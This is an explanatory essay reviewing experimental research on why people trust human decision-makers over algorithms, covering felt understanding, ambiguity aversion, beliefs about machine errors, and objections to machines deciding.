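Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) offer another answer in *The Human Black-Box*: people mistakenly think they know how the judge decides. They have some sense of how they would decide the case themselves and assume the judge does roughly the same, which psychologists call projection. People project less onto an algorithm, so they notice that they don't know how it works.

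People want explanations from both humans and algorithms, but more strongly from algorithms. In three experiments, each with about 200 online participants, each person read about a decision made by either a human or an algorithm. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they felt that the decision-maker should have to explain what information it used and how it weighed that information. The average ratings were 5.79 for a sentencing algorithm and 5.17 for a judge; 5.66 for a hiring algorithm and 4.73 for a recruiter; and 5.77 for a diagnostic algorithm and 5.43 for a radiologist.

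### Asking people to explain what they think they understand

Bonezzi and colleagues tested whether the feeling of understanding is justified, using a method from research on the *illusion of explanatory depth*, the tendency to think you understand how something works in more detail than you do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion in 2002. In their study, as *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts, participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, such as capital cities, or of procedures, such as cooking pasta, so the illusion is more than general overconfidence.

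In the version by Bonezzi and colleagues, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how a judge or an algorithm evaluates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They then described the process step by step, writing "GAP" wherever they didn't know something, and rated their understanding again. Young (2022) reports in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made*, an account for the British Psychological Society, that the first experiments covered judges, recruiters and radiologists. In all three settings, people claimed to understand the human better than the algorithm. Trying to explain the process lowered both ratings, but it lowered the rating for the human more, and in some settings the difference disappeared.

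A lower rating may only mean that failing to explain something left people feeling generally ignorant, not that they discovered a gap in what they know about judges. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one thing, such as how a zip works, also makes people less sure that they understand unrelated things, such as how snow forms. That feeling should lower the ratings for judges and algorithms alike, though, so it can't easily explain why the judge's rating fell further.

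### Making people project more or less

If projection creates the illusion, then changing how much people project should change how well they think they understand the human, but not how well they think they understand the algorithm. Bonezzi and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 400 participants each.

The first concerned parole. Some participants read that evaluating defendants is easy and that ordinary people are good at it, while others read that it is very difficult and that ordinary people are bad at it. Reading that the task is easy should make people feel that they could do it themselves, a feeling they can then project.

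The second experiment concerned radiologists who read scans for signs of arthritis. Before rating their understanding, some participants wrote about how they fundamentally differ from a radiologist or from an algorithm. In a separate check with 200 people, this task made radiologists seem less similar to the participants (3.66 on a seven-point scale, down from 4.59) but did not significantly change how similar algorithms seemed. The table shows felt understanding in both experiments.

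| Decision-maker and condition | Before explaining | After explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, task described as easy | 4.64 | 3.26 |
| Algorithm, task described as easy | 3.96 | 3.23 |
| Judge, task described as difficult | 3.76 | 3.29 |
| Algorithm, task described as difficult | 3.99 | 3.08 |
| Radiologist, no writing task | 4.17 | 3.11 |
| Algorithm, no writing task | 3.23 | 2.72 |
| Radiologist, after writing about differences | 3.25 | 2.89 |
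| Algorithm, after writing about differences | 3.51 | 2.86 |

Both manipulations had the effect that projection predicts. People who read that the task was difficult claimed to understand the judge no better than the algorithm. People who had thought about how they differ from a radiologist likewise claimed to understand the radiologist no better than the algorithm. Neither manipulation significantly changed the ratings for the algorithms. After people tried to explain the decision, their ratings of their own understanding were about 3, regardless of who had made the decision or what they had read.

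This is good evidence about where the feeling of understanding comes from. So far, though, nobody in these experiments had to trust anyone.

### How much of the trust gap this explains

In a further experiment by Bonezzi and colleagues, three hundred people imagined applying for a job, recording a video interview and failing the screening. Some read that a recruiter had watched the video, and others that an algorithm had. A third group also read about a recruiter, but first wrote about how different they were from a recruiter. Everyone rated how well they understood the process and how much they would trust the decision.

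| Who screened the video | Felt understanding | Trust in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | 5.61 | 4.05 |
| Recruiter, after writing about differences | 4.58 | 3.63 |
| Algorithm | 4.09 | 2.88 |

Thinking about the differences lowered both people's understanding of the recruiter and their trust, as it should if the argument is right. But understanding fell by one point and trust by only 0.42. The algorithm was then just half a point behind this recruiter in understanding but 0.75 behind in trust, so people must also trust the algorithm less for some other reason.

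The researchers' own analysis supports this. They estimated that people's sense of understanding how each one decides accounts for 0.44 of the 1.18-point trust gap between recruiter and algorithm, a little over a third. Even this could be too high, because the estimate assumes that understanding produces trust, and people who already trust recruiters may be readier to say that they understand them.

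Young suggests that a judge's career could explain the rest of the gap. Becoming a judge takes years and the competition is fierce, so people may expect judges to decide well without knowing how they decide. A solid record could reassure people about an algorithm in the same way. This reason for trusting a judge concerns accuracy, so it doesn't require any illusion about the process.

### Explaining how an algorithm checks a mole

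Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, took the argument a step further by trying to remove the reluctance. They ran five preregistered experiments with 2,699 people. In the first, they found the same illusion in medicine. According to Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020), a summary of the working paper, participants rated how well they understood the way a dermatologist, or an algorithm, finds cancer on skin scans, then explained it and rated their understanding again. The rating fell significantly for the dermatologist but not for the algorithm.

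In early results from the project, people's ratings of their own understanding fell after they tried to explain, from 5.08 to 4.52 for the dermatologist and from 3.99 to 3.83 for the algorithm. They still claimed to understand the dermatologist better, so an illusion of understanding accounts for only part of the difference in this setting.

Two later experiments tested whether explaining the process would reduce this distrust. Some participants saw a single diagram of how a doctor or an algorithm diagnoses skin cancer from photographs of moles. One version listed four features: asymmetry, border, colour and diameter. Participants then said how likely they were to use a service that relied on that doctor or algorithm. The published paper reports that the explanations made people more willing to use the algorithm.

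Early results from 2,296 people suggest how much more willing people were to use the algorithm after seeing the diagram. In one of the two experiments, people who saw no diagram were 0.57 points less willing to use the algorithm than the doctor on a seven-point scale. Among people who saw the diagram, the difference was 0.01, which strongly supports the argument. In the other experiment, the diagram only reduced the difference from 1.08 to 0.58, even though people who saw it felt that they understood the algorithm almost as well as the doctor (5.92 against 6.15).

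It's also hard to say what the diagram taught people. Someone who learns that an algorithm checks a mole's border and colour may feel they understand the algorithm better, but may also conclude that it is more accurate than they had assumed, which could by itself make them more willing to use it.

The evidence so far concerns what people say they would do. To test behaviour, Cadario and colleagues placed Google ads for a real app that checks moles. In the early results, 6.36% of showings led to a click when the ad said that the algorithm compares a mole's shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles, against 3.29% when it said only that the algorithm checks for cancerous moles. The ads appeared 14,013 times. Nearly doubling the clicks is impressive for a few words, but a click commits a person to nothing, and a more specific ad might attract more clicks for any product. The researchers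 also ran no matching ad for a human doctor, so we can't tell whether the words reduced a preference for humans.

### Feeling that you understand, and actually understanding

According to the argument about the patient and her mole, understanding a system helps her judge when it will be wrong. A diagram might make her feel able to judge this without making her any better at it. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) measured how predictable a system felt separately from how well people could predict it. In an experiment with 200 people and a program that classifies the sentiment of texts, explanations changed how predictable the program felt but did not make people any better at predicting what it would do. When randomness was added to the program, people predicted it less well but did not find it less predictable.

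People who found the program more predictable did tend to predict it better, but explanations changed how predictable it felt without changing how well people predicted it. The dermatologist's advantage comes partly from people thinking they understand a dermatologist's decisions better than they do, and a single diagram may remove that advantage by creating a similar illusion about the algorithm.

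Not understanding AI can even attract people to it. In *Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who know less about AI are more open to using it because it seems magical to them. This is true even though they often think AI is less capable and less ethical than better-informed people do. In the full paper, *Lower artificial intelligence literacy predicts greater AI receptivity*, the researchers link this to tasks that seem to need distinctively human qualities, and warn that demystifying AI could make it less appealing. Longoni also co-wrote the skin cancer paper.

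Both findings can be true. People may enjoy mystery only when little depends on the result, as when they try out a fascinating new tool rather than let it replace a dermatologist. Ambiguity aversion theory could also explain the appeal if users expect little of the AI, because people often seek unknown odds when they think success is unlikely. The researchers instead attribute the appeal to awe, but under either explanation, an unknown process doesn't put people off by itself.

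### A leak with a 30% chance, or somewhere between 10% and 50%

Unlike the studies discussed so far, *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) varied how precisely people knew the odds. Its 610 participants made choices for real money, with 50 coins worth a dollar. They could take a standard basket of products worth 20 coins, or let an AI personalise the basket and get 35 coins. To personalise it, the AI used data about the participant, which might then leak to an algorithm that set prices in the next stage. A leak raised the price there by 30 coins.

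Some participants learned that the chance of a leak was 30%, while others learned only that it was between 10% and 50%. The data were either sensitive facts (gender, age and income range) or measured preferences, such as attitudes to risk. A neutral group also shared its data but faced no risk of a leak. Its members instead paid the same 30 coins if they lost a lottery with the same odds.

When people knew the chance was exactly 30%, about half of each group chose the AI, whether or not they faced a possible leak. When they knew only the range, 56% of the neutral group chose the AI, compared with 42% of those whose preference data might be leaked and 34% of those whose sensitive data might be. Vague odds seem to matter here, and this time the evidence comes from a paid choice.

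But people in the neutral group, who faced the same vague odds of losing the same money, chose the AI no less often than people who knew the odds. Erlei and colleagues conclude that classic ambiguity aversion cannot explain the pattern. They suggest that vague odds made people pessimistic about the chance of a leak, and that this pessimism deterred those who would also feel betrayed by one from choosing the AI.

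Ambiguity aversion could still play a part in combination with the dislike of a leak. At a known 30%, the personalised basket is worth 35 − 0.3 × 30 = 26 coins on average. Under alpha-maxmin, where α is the weight on the worst case, the range of 10% to 50% makes it worth

35 − 30 × (0.1(1 − α) + 0.5α) = 32 − 12α

Someone with α = 0.8 values the AI with the range at 22.4 coins, more than the standard basket's 20, so they take it in the neutral group. If the thought of a leak bothers this person as much as losing 4 coins would, the AI is worth 22 coins to them at a known 30%, and they still take it. With the range, it is worth only 18.4, so they refuse.

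The problem with this defense is that about half of the neutral group refused the AI even at a known 30%, although it paid more on average. Many people were evidently already refusing, or close to it, for reasons such as risk aversion. If they also disliked vague odds, the range should have led a few more of them to refuse, but it didn't.

The groups had only about 100 members each, and part of the contrast comes from the neutral group's rise to 56%. The fall from about 50% to 42% for preference data when the odds became vague could easily be due to chance, but the fall to 34% for sensitive data is harder to explain that way.

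Participants could also bid for a label that would remove the risk of a leak in a second round. Those who had chosen the AI offered more than the 15 coins that personalisation could earn them, which Erlei and colleagues interpret as a strong wish for certainty. But they offered 17.3 coins when they knew the odds and 18.3 when they didn't, so ambiguity explained little of that wish.

The experiment also doesn't address the patient's problem. People were unsure how likely a leak was, not how the AI chose products, and the personalised basket was certain to be worth 35 coins.

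### When not understanding counts as ambiguity aversion

Bonezzi and colleagues and Cadario and colleagues both measured how well people felt they understood the decision process. The first team also measured trust, and the second measured stated willingness and clicks. Neither measured how people feel about unknown odds. Two patients might both say that they don't understand how an algorithm reads a scan, but one thinks it is probably wrong a lot, while the other thinks it is right somewhere between 60% and 100% of the time and dislikes not knowing where in that range. Only the second is averse to ambiguity, but both would give the same answers in these experiments.

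The design of the experiments makes it even harder to attribute the distrust to ambiguity aversion. Each participant read about either a human or an algorithm, and ambiguity aversion shrinks when people judge one option at a time. Yet the trust gap between the recruiter and the algorithm was large, at 0.82 standard deviations. It would be surprising if a dislike of unknown odds produced so large a gap in the setting where it is usually weakest.

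Defenders can reasonably reply that this objection requires the wrong measurement. According to the competence hypothesis, people avoid the unknown urn because they feel ignorant about it. Heath and Tversky define the feeling of competence by what a person knows compared with what can be known, and cite an experiment in which people avoided the urn more when they expected others to see what was in it. A patient may feel similarly ignorant about an algorithm. With a doctor, she feels she knows most of what there is to know, because she has projected her own reasoning onto the doctor. If this is right, people avoid unknown urns because they lack felt understanding, which is what both teams measured.

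The reply also addresses the problem of separate judgments. Fox and Tversky say that ambiguity aversion can arise when people compare themselves with others who know more, as well as when they compare a bet with a clearer one. The word "algorithm" might bring such knowledgeable people to mind even when no human alternative is offered. But nobody in these experiments reported making that comparison, so this part of the reply is a guess.

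The reply relies on the competence hypothesis, which Heath and Tversky proposed as an alternative to ambiguity aversion. Moore and colleagues found that the two have separate effects. The reply therefore attributes distrust of AI to people feeling ignorant about it, rather than to ambiguity aversion. This could well explain part of the distrust, but it leads to different advice, since people who dislike feeling ignorant may want the diagram more than a reliable accuracy figure.

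## The case that people distrust AI because of what they believe about its errors

Suppose a patient thinks an algorithm reads scans correctly 70% of the time and her doctor 75% of the time. She will choose the doctor even if unknown odds don't bother her. If she is wrong about the algorithm's accuracy, a convincing record should correct the mistake.

People can also accept that an AI is more accurate on average and still prefer a human, because some errors matter more to them than others. One forecaster might always be slightly wrong, while another is often exactly right but sometimes badly wrong. Someone who mainly wants an exact answer could choose the second, even if its average error is larger. This might be why some participants in the MBA study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) bet on a human after watching a model do better.

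### Caring most about being exactly right

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, ran nine studies with 4,820 people and found *diminishing sensitivity to error*, meaning that each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. For example, according to the business school Chicago Booth's account of the research, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between forecasts that are off by 10 and 12.

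Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People’s Preferences for Predictions*, expresses the idea as a formula. If p(e) is the chance that a forecast is off by e, and P(e) is how bad an error of that size feels, people prefer the forecast with the lowest

expected penalty = sum, over every possible error e, of P(e) × p(e)

For someone who only wants to minimize average error, P(e) = e. With diminishing sensitivity, P(e) rises steeply at first and then flattens, like the square root of e.

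Suppose an algorithm is always off by 9, while a human is exactly right 40% of the time and off by 16 the other 60%. The human's average error is larger, at 9.6. But if the penalty is the square root of the error, the algorithm's penalty is √9 = 3 and the human's average penalty is 0.6 × √16 = 2.4, so the human looks better.

This matters most when a task is unpredictable, because then even the best algorithm makes large errors. If the algorithm is off by 1 and the human by 4, the penalties are 1 and 2. If they are off by 21 and 24, the penalties are about 4.6 and 4.9. The algorithm is 3 units closer in both cases, but its advantage feels only a third as large in the second. A modest chance that the human will be exactly right can then outweigh that advantage.

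In one experiment, participants would pay more to upgrade to a forecasting model with a better chance of being perfect than to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings. Every option was a model, so feelings about machines can't explain the choice.

Other participants chose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. The less predictable the task, the more often they chose their own, even when they recognised that the algorithm did better on average. They thought they were more likely than the algorithm to make a perfect prediction. They were probably mistaken, since unpredictability lowers everybody's chances. The result therefore seems to reflect both a preference for exact answers and a false belief about who is more likely to give them.

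Dietvorst's later paper reports 16 studies in which people made or judged predictions. One example is a random number generator that produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, where the average is 3.2 but the most common number is 5. A statistician who wants to avoid large errors might predict 3.2, which can never be exactly right, while someone who wants the best chance of being exactly right should predict 5. Participants tended to predict the most likely value, and they preferred models built with diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that each additional unit of error counts for less. People may therefore reject a standard model partly because its designers tried to avoid large errors, while its users care more about being exactly right.

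Diminishing sensitivity could explain why people reject an AI's sales forecast, but it doesn't extend easily to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a mole is cancerous. That diagnosis is either right or wrong, so there are no small and large errors for people to weigh differently. However heavily they penalize a wrong diagnosis, the more accurate source has the lower expected penalty.

### Unknown odds should push people towards the algorithm

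A preference for variable forecasts is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of uncertainty. In the example, someone who dislikes uncertainty should choose the algorithm, because they know it will be off by 9. But both sets of odds are known, so choosing the human means seeking risk, and a person who seeks risk could still avoid ambiguity.

The conflict becomes sharper if the human's odds are vague. According to Chicago Booth, Dietvorst describes the appeal of human forecasters in these terms: "You don't quite know what's coming with a human." Suppose people know only that the human is exactly right between 20% and 60% of the time, and otherwise off by 16. Under alpha-maxmin, where α is the weight on the worst case, the human's penalty is

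4 × (1 − (0.2α + 0.6(1 − α))) = 1.6 + 1.6α

At α = 0.5, the human's penalty is 2.4 and the algorithm's is 3, so people choose the human. At α = 1, the human's penalty rises to 3.2, so they choose the algorithm. The more people dislike unknown odds, the better the algorithm looks by comparison. If ambiguity aversion were the main influence in such tasks, it would make people trust the algorithm more.

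This argument assumes that people see humans as the less predictable forecasters. They may not see themselves that way, and the participants who rejected the best possible algorithm chose their own predictions instead. People may not see every AI as consistent either. If a chatbot answers one question brilliantly and gets the next one badly wrong, diminishing sensitivity should make people more willing to use it, while ambiguity aversion should put them off. Dietvorst suggests that people may think machine-learning systems are more likely than fixed algorithms to make near-perfect forecasts, because such systems improve over time, but he hasn't tested this.

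### Harder tasks and less predictable tasks

In three experiments with 1,500 people, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, found that people relied more on algorithms when a task was harder. One might expect the opposite if people reject algorithms when a task is unpredictable. Participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, received advice and then revised their estimate. They were told that the advice came either from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or from the average guess of 5,000 people.

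In the first experiment, the advice was always correct. On easy photographs, participants gave about 0.11 more weight to advice from the algorithm than to the same advice from the crowd. On hard ones, the gap grew by 0.04. In the second experiment, each person received both kinds of advice. The algorithm had no significant advantage on easy photographs, but its advantage again grew by about 0.04 on hard ones. These increases are modest compared with the effect of difficulty on the weight people gave to advice in general, which was 0.15 in the simplest analysis of the first experiment.

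The two results can both be right because a hard task isn't necessarily an unpredictable one. A photograph of a huge crowd contains a definite number of people. A person has little chance of guessing that number by eye, but an algorithm might come close. Next quarter's demand for a product depends on events that haven't happened yet, so even an algorithm can't reliably come close. If people choose whichever method they think is most likely to be almost exactly right, they should rely on the algorithm for the crowd and may abandon it for the sales forecast.

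The experiments also differed in the alternative to the algorithm, which was a crowd in Bogert and colleagues' work and people's own judgment in the experiments on unpredictability. An experiment would have to vary difficulty and unpredictability separately to show that this explains the difference. Bogert and colleagues also note that earlier research found that difficulty either made no difference or reduced reliance on algorithms.

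Ambiguity aversion doesn't readily predict this finding. People favoured the algorithm most when a photograph was hard, which is when they are least able to check advice, even though they knew almost nothing about its accuracy. But they knew just as little about the crowd's accuracy, so perhaps neither source seemed safer.

The third experiment somewhat supports the idea that people judge machines' errors more harshly. Half of the advice was now twice the correct number. Participants gave bad advice 0.11 less weight than good advice when it came from the crowd, and more than 0.14 less when it came from the algorithm. This difference was small and barely statistically significant, and participants still relied more on the algorithm overall.

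### Telling beliefs apart from dislike

None of these experiments directly separates people who think an algorithm is worse from people who simply don't like it. Antoniou built a model to do this, adapting one that economists had used to study gender discrimination. In it, an evaluator judges a piece of work after learning whether a human or an algorithm produced it. The evaluator's bias is

algorithm aversion = w × (μH − μA) + (cA − cH)

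Here μH and μA are the average abilities that the evaluator expects of humans and algorithms, and cH and cA measure how much the evaluator dislikes work from each. The weight w is the share of the judgement based on prior expectations, and the remainder is based on the work itself. It shrinks towards 0 as the quality of the work becomes easier to see.

Suppose an evaluator expects economists to score 60 out of 100 and chatbots to score 50, and her dislike of chatbots takes another 2 points off their scores. If she can't tell much from the answer and the weight she gives her expectations, w, is 0.5, her bias against chatbots is 0.5 × 10 + 2 = 7 points. If the answer is easy to check and w is 0.1, her bias falls to 3 points. If she can see the quality perfectly, only the 2 points of dislike remain. So the part of the aversion that fades as quality becomes clearer comes from beliefs, and the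 rest comes from dislike.

Antoniou tested this in March 2025 with 349 people in the UK. Each judged whether five answers to multiple-choice economics questions were correct and earned £0.50 for every accurate judgement. Half saw "objective" questions with a mathematical answer, such as how likely a random student is to win a scholarship that goes to 5% of applicants. The others saw "subjective" questions that call for judgement, such as whether limiting rents would help more people find homes. One group read that the answers came from economists, another read that they came from AI chatbots, and a third read nothing about the source. The answers were the same whatever the stated source, and three of the five were correct.

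The table shows the average number of answers participants accepted minus the number they rejected. Someone who judged every answer accurately would score 1.

| Source given | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | −0.59 | 0.94 |
| AI chatbots | −0.47 | 0.68 |
| None | −1.63 | 0.33 |

Antoniou had expected economists to do better than chatbots on the subjective questions, but the difference of 0.26 was not statistically significant. The difference on objective questions was even smaller and in the opposite direction. The gap between economists and chatbots did not differ significantly between the two kinds of question. On objective questions, people accepted more answers when they knew the source, whether an economist or a chatbot.

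Antoniou also expected attitudes and personal characteristics to affect people's judgements. People who said they trusted algorithms to make accurate decisions accepted more of the chatbots' answers, but a second measure of trust, averaged across six specific tasks, did not predict people's judgements, and neither did gender, age or education.

These results seem to show that people neither expected less of chatbots nor disliked them, but the experiment was too small to reliably detect an effect of the usual size. Antoniou calculates that it had only about a 52% chance of detecting a difference of 0.34 standard deviations, and the average aversion in the meta-analyses is about half that or less. Antoniou also tested whether the difference on objective questions was negligible, but counted anything under 1.5 votes, roughly two thirds of a standard deviation, as negligible, so that test could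 not rule out typical algorithm aversion.

The comparison between the two kinds of question may not have worked as intended either. Subjective questions were supposed to make the quality of answers harder to judge, but participants judged 1.18 more of the five answers accurately on them. If those answers were easier to judge, the model predicts less belief-based aversion for subjective questions, not more.

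Even a clear result would not have ruled out ambiguity aversion. The model assumes that evaluators are equally unsure about humans and algorithms, so it leaves out any dislike of unknown odds. But that dislike should also fade as the quality of an answer becomes easier to see, so in Antoniou's test it would have looked like a belief that chatbots are worse.

### Investors and an AI's stock forecast

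Stradi and Verdickt's *Man vs. Machine* (2024) found some distrust of AI in four experiments with 3,600 US investors. In the main experiment, 1,800 people estimated the next year's return of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, then read a forecast of 5% and estimated again. The forecast came from analysts at the bank Goldman Sachs, from those analysts using AI, or from an AI model alone.

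People who read the analysts' forecast closed about 52% of the gap between their first estimate and the forecast, compared with about 47% when the analysts used AI. For someone who first expected 9%, the use of AI would leave their final estimate roughly 0.2 percentage points further from the forecast. When the forecast came from AI alone, the estimated difference was smaller still and not statistically significant, though people rated the AI's forecast as less credible by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

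Low credibility ratings could come from believing that the AI is inaccurate or from not knowing how good it is, which would be closer to ambiguity. The first explanation fits less well with the investors' ratings before they read the forecast, when they judged AI about as capable as the bank's analysts, though they trusted it slightly less.

Another part of the main experiment comes closer to varying ambiguity. Some investors learned that forecasts from 14 banks averaged 5%, and others also learned that the forecasts ranged from −3.1% to 8.7% or from −6.1% to 17.4%. If AI forecasts seemed more uncertain, the banks' disagreement might have affected investors differently when their first forecast came from an AI. Stradi and Verdickt found no significant difference. But investors could infer little about an AI's accuracy from the banks' disagreement, so this is weak evidence against ambiguity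 aversion.

The last experiment gave 600 other investors the same 5% forecast from an AI model but varied what they learned about its method. Some learned nothing, and others learned that it used ordinary least squares (a basic statistical technique that fits a line to data), a "best linear unbiased estimator" or a deep neural network. Investors moved further towards the forecast when told the method was least squares than when told nothing. The other two descriptions had no significant effect, so there is no clear sign that mentioning deep learning reduced trust.

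Stradi and Verdickt suggest that investors avoid methods that sound complex or prefer those they have heard of. Comparing "least squares" with "best linear unbiased estimator" is useful because both names describe the same method under textbook conditions. If people respond to one name and not the other, they are probably not responding to what the method does.

Investors may still think that least squares forecasts better than deep learning, although Stradi and Verdickt cite research showing that deep learning predicts returns considerably better. Or they may expect the two methods to be equally accurate but feel surer of their estimate for least squares, as ambiguity aversion would require. The experiment shows that describing a process can change trust, but it can't show why without investors' best guesses and ranges for each method's accuracy.

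### Learning from the same track record

If distrust comes from beliefs, people may form those beliefs differently for machines, even from the same run of successes and failures. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, tested this with 900 people and analysed 810, leaving out the fastest and slowest. Participants saw 24 records, each listing the outcomes of eight attempts as successes or failures, and decided for each whether to count on the next attempt succeeding. One group thought the records came from AI models predicting stock prices, another from people making the same predictions, and a third from rolls of dice. All three groups saw the same records.

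People had no lower opinion of AI overall. The typical participant in every group counted on success in 12 of the 24 cases. Participants counted on success more often after a record of mostly successes than after one of mostly failures, by 61 percentage points for a human forecaster, 56 points for an AI and 30 points for dice.

People may react less to an AI's record than to a human's, but the evidence is mixed. The difference between 56 and 61 points was not significant in a simple test, but it was clear in a regression that used every individual decision. If the difference is real, it doesn't fit the idea that people punish machines more for mistakes. After a record of mostly failures, people were slightly more likely to rely on the AI than on the human. Bogert and colleagues found the reverse for bad advice about counts in photographs. Perhaps people expect software to count well but don't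 expect anyone to predict stock prices, so they learn less about the software from a failed stock prediction.

A weaker reaction to an AI's record could also be a mild form of ambiguity-generated insensitivity, in which people treat good and bad records as more alike than they are. But people could just as well believe that eight results reveal less about a machine's ability than about a person's. Telling these explanations apart requires measuring people's attitudes to ambiguity.

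Participants then learned how well they had done and chose whether to get one more record from an AI or a human. Herold and colleagues had arranged the outcomes so that the most common answers were mostly right for some participants and mostly wrong for others.

| Source of the first 24 records | Chose AI after mostly poor results | Chose AI after mostly good results |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 47% | 65% |
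| Human | 88% | 75% |
| Dice | 84% | 79% |

Most people chose the AI, including those who had seen neither an AI nor a human before. Even among those who had done badly with AI records, nearly half chose AI again, while only 12% of those who had done badly with human records chose a human again. The effect of good or bad results on whether people made the same choice again did not differ significantly between AI and human. The feedback was about participants' own guesses, not the forecaster's accuracy, so this is a less direct test than the MBA study, but it gives no sign that people tolerate bad results less with an AI than with a human.

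### Never finding out that the machine is better

People in these experiments could see every success and failure, but professionals often can't. A doctor who decides against a biopsy may never learn whether the patient had cancer, so she can't tell whether a machine that recommended the biopsy was right.

In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) analyse this problem mathematically. A decision-maker oversees a machine without knowing whether it is better or worse than she is. In each case she forms her own view, receives the machine's recommendation and makes what seems the best choice for that patient. She finds out whether the machine was right only if she acts. She then updates her belief about the machine's ability using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If she doesn't act, her belief stays the same.

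Suppose 10 in every 100 patients have cancer. A doctor suspects cancer in 80% of the patients who have it and 20% of those who don't. A machine could be one of two kinds, and it is actually the better kind. The better kind flags 90% of the patients with cancer and 10% of the healthy ones, and the worse kind flags 70% and 30%.

While the doctor trusts the machine, she biopsies only the patients it flags, of whom 9 have cancer and 9 are healthy. A worse machine is three times as likely to flag a healthy patient, so each false alarm divides her odds that the machine is the better one by three. Each confirmed cancer multiplies those odds by only about 1.3 (90% divided by 70%), so her trust falls overall. The machine also correctly cleared 81 healthy patients, but she didn't biopsy them, so they don't raise her trust.

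Once she has lost trust, she goes by her own judgement and biopsies the 26 patients she suspects, 18 of whom are healthy. The machine had cleared about 16 of those 18. When she sees this, her trust recovers. She goes back to following its flags, and the false alarms start to wear down her trust again.

De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this can go on forever. When the machine is better, the doctor is certain to become convinced of it only if the condition is common enough, which in this example means that more than about a third of patients have cancer. Otherwise she keeps overruling the machine, though she never ignores it completely. If the machine is worse and more than about 65% of patients have cancer, she may become convinced that it is better, because she sees many of the cancers it catches and few of those it misses.

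This doctor tries to make the best decision for every patient and has no aversion to machines or unknown odds, yet she overrules a better machine throughout her career. *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, a summary from the researchers' business school, ESMT Berlin, therefore warns against assuming that people who regularly override an algorithm are averse to it. The model produces the same pattern if the doctor also gives some extra weight to her own judgement, so it could be hard to tell from her decisions whether they reflect real mistrust or incomplete learning.

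The result depends on the doctor drawing no conclusions from the cases she doesn't check. A more careful doctor in the example would notice that half of the machine's flags turned out to be cancer, whereas a worse machine would be right about only a fifth. She could then recognise the better machine without extra biopsies. De Véricourt and Gurkan don't test how real doctors reason, so their model shows how overruling could persist without aversion but doesn't measure how often this happens.

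If real overseers do learn this way, the model also weakens the usual contrast between beliefs and ambiguity. A doctor could see thousands of a machine's recommendations over many years and still not know how accurate it is. If she also disliked unknown odds, she would have a further reason to overrule it. She could get some of the missing results by following up patients who didn't have a biopsy to see who later develops cancer.

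## The case that people object to machines deciding even when they know how they decide

Someone could know exactly how a machine decides and how often it is right and still want a person to decide. In one European survey, 64% of respondents agreed that algorithms might be objective but said they felt uneasy about computers making decisions about them. If this unease is an objection to machines deciding rather than a doubt about the results, neither an explanation nor a good track record will remove it.

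Survey respondents don't have to pay for the preference they state, though, so they may choose the answer that sounds more humane. Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz (2022) therefore made people pay for their preference.

### A fairness rule that nobody can bend

In their first experiment, 60 students worked in pairs and 30 others acted as deciders. Each worker had eight minutes to drag sliders to the middle position and earned 10 cents for each one. The computer then doubled the earnings of one worker in each pair, chosen at random, and pooled the pair's money. People could reasonably disagree about how to split it, since one worker might have earned more and the other might have been luckier. Each decider had voted for one of six rules for splitting the money, such as equal shares or winner takes all, and the computer had drawn one of their votes.

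Before starting, workers could pay 10 cents to choose whether a computer or a human would apply the rule. The computer would apply it automatically. The human would see what each worker had earned and could then keep the rule or switch to another of the six rules at no cost. Workers knew how the rule had been chosen and what each option allowed, but not what the rules were or which one had been drawn. Thirty-three of the 60 paid for the human, 11 paid for the computer and 16 didn't pay for either.

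In the second experiment, the human decider would lose a €10 payment for changing the rule. Of 58 new workers, only 8 paid for the human, while 11 paid for the computer and 39 didn't pay. So the first group was probably paying for a human who was free to depart from the rule, not just for any human. But the second experiment was small and couldn't detect a preference worth less than 10 cents, so it could have missed a weak preference for humans. The students also came from a technical university and may have been unusually comfortable with machines.

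This is the sharpest counterexample to the ambiguity explanation, because the algorithm was the more predictable decider. Workers didn't know which rule the computer would apply, but they were equally unsure which rule the human would start from, and the human might then change it. Suppose a worker thinks there is a 40% to 60% chance that the drawn rule suits her. If the human might change it for better or worse, she might put the chance at 30% to 70%. Under alpha-maxmin, where α is the weight on the worst case, the two options are worth

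computer = 0.6 − 0.2α

human = 0.7 − 0.4α

Anyone with α above 0.5 should prefer the computer. In this experiment the computer seemed more predictable than the human, yet three times as many people paid for the human. Defenders of the ambiguity explanation therefore can't say, as they can in most experiments, that the AI seemed less predictable.

Jauernig and colleagues suggest that weak performers chose a human decider because they hoped for mercy. Workers who ended up with a human positioned 19 sliders on average, compared with 28 for those who ended up with the computer. But workers chose before doing the task, so they may also have tried less hard once they expected leniency. If they did hope for mercy, they misjudged the deciders, because only 4 of the 20 who could change the rule freely did so, and all 4 switched to the rule they had originally voted for.

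Workers who expected to do badly might also have liked the human's vaguer odds, since people often seek ambiguity when success seems unlikely. Ambiguity would then have affected their choice, but in the opposite direction from ambiguity aversion.

The computer in these experiments was a simple program with a fixed rule. A language model can take unusual circumstances into account, so people might object to it less on these grounds. But it would also be harder to predict, and Jauernig and colleagues didn't test whether people would accept that trade-off.

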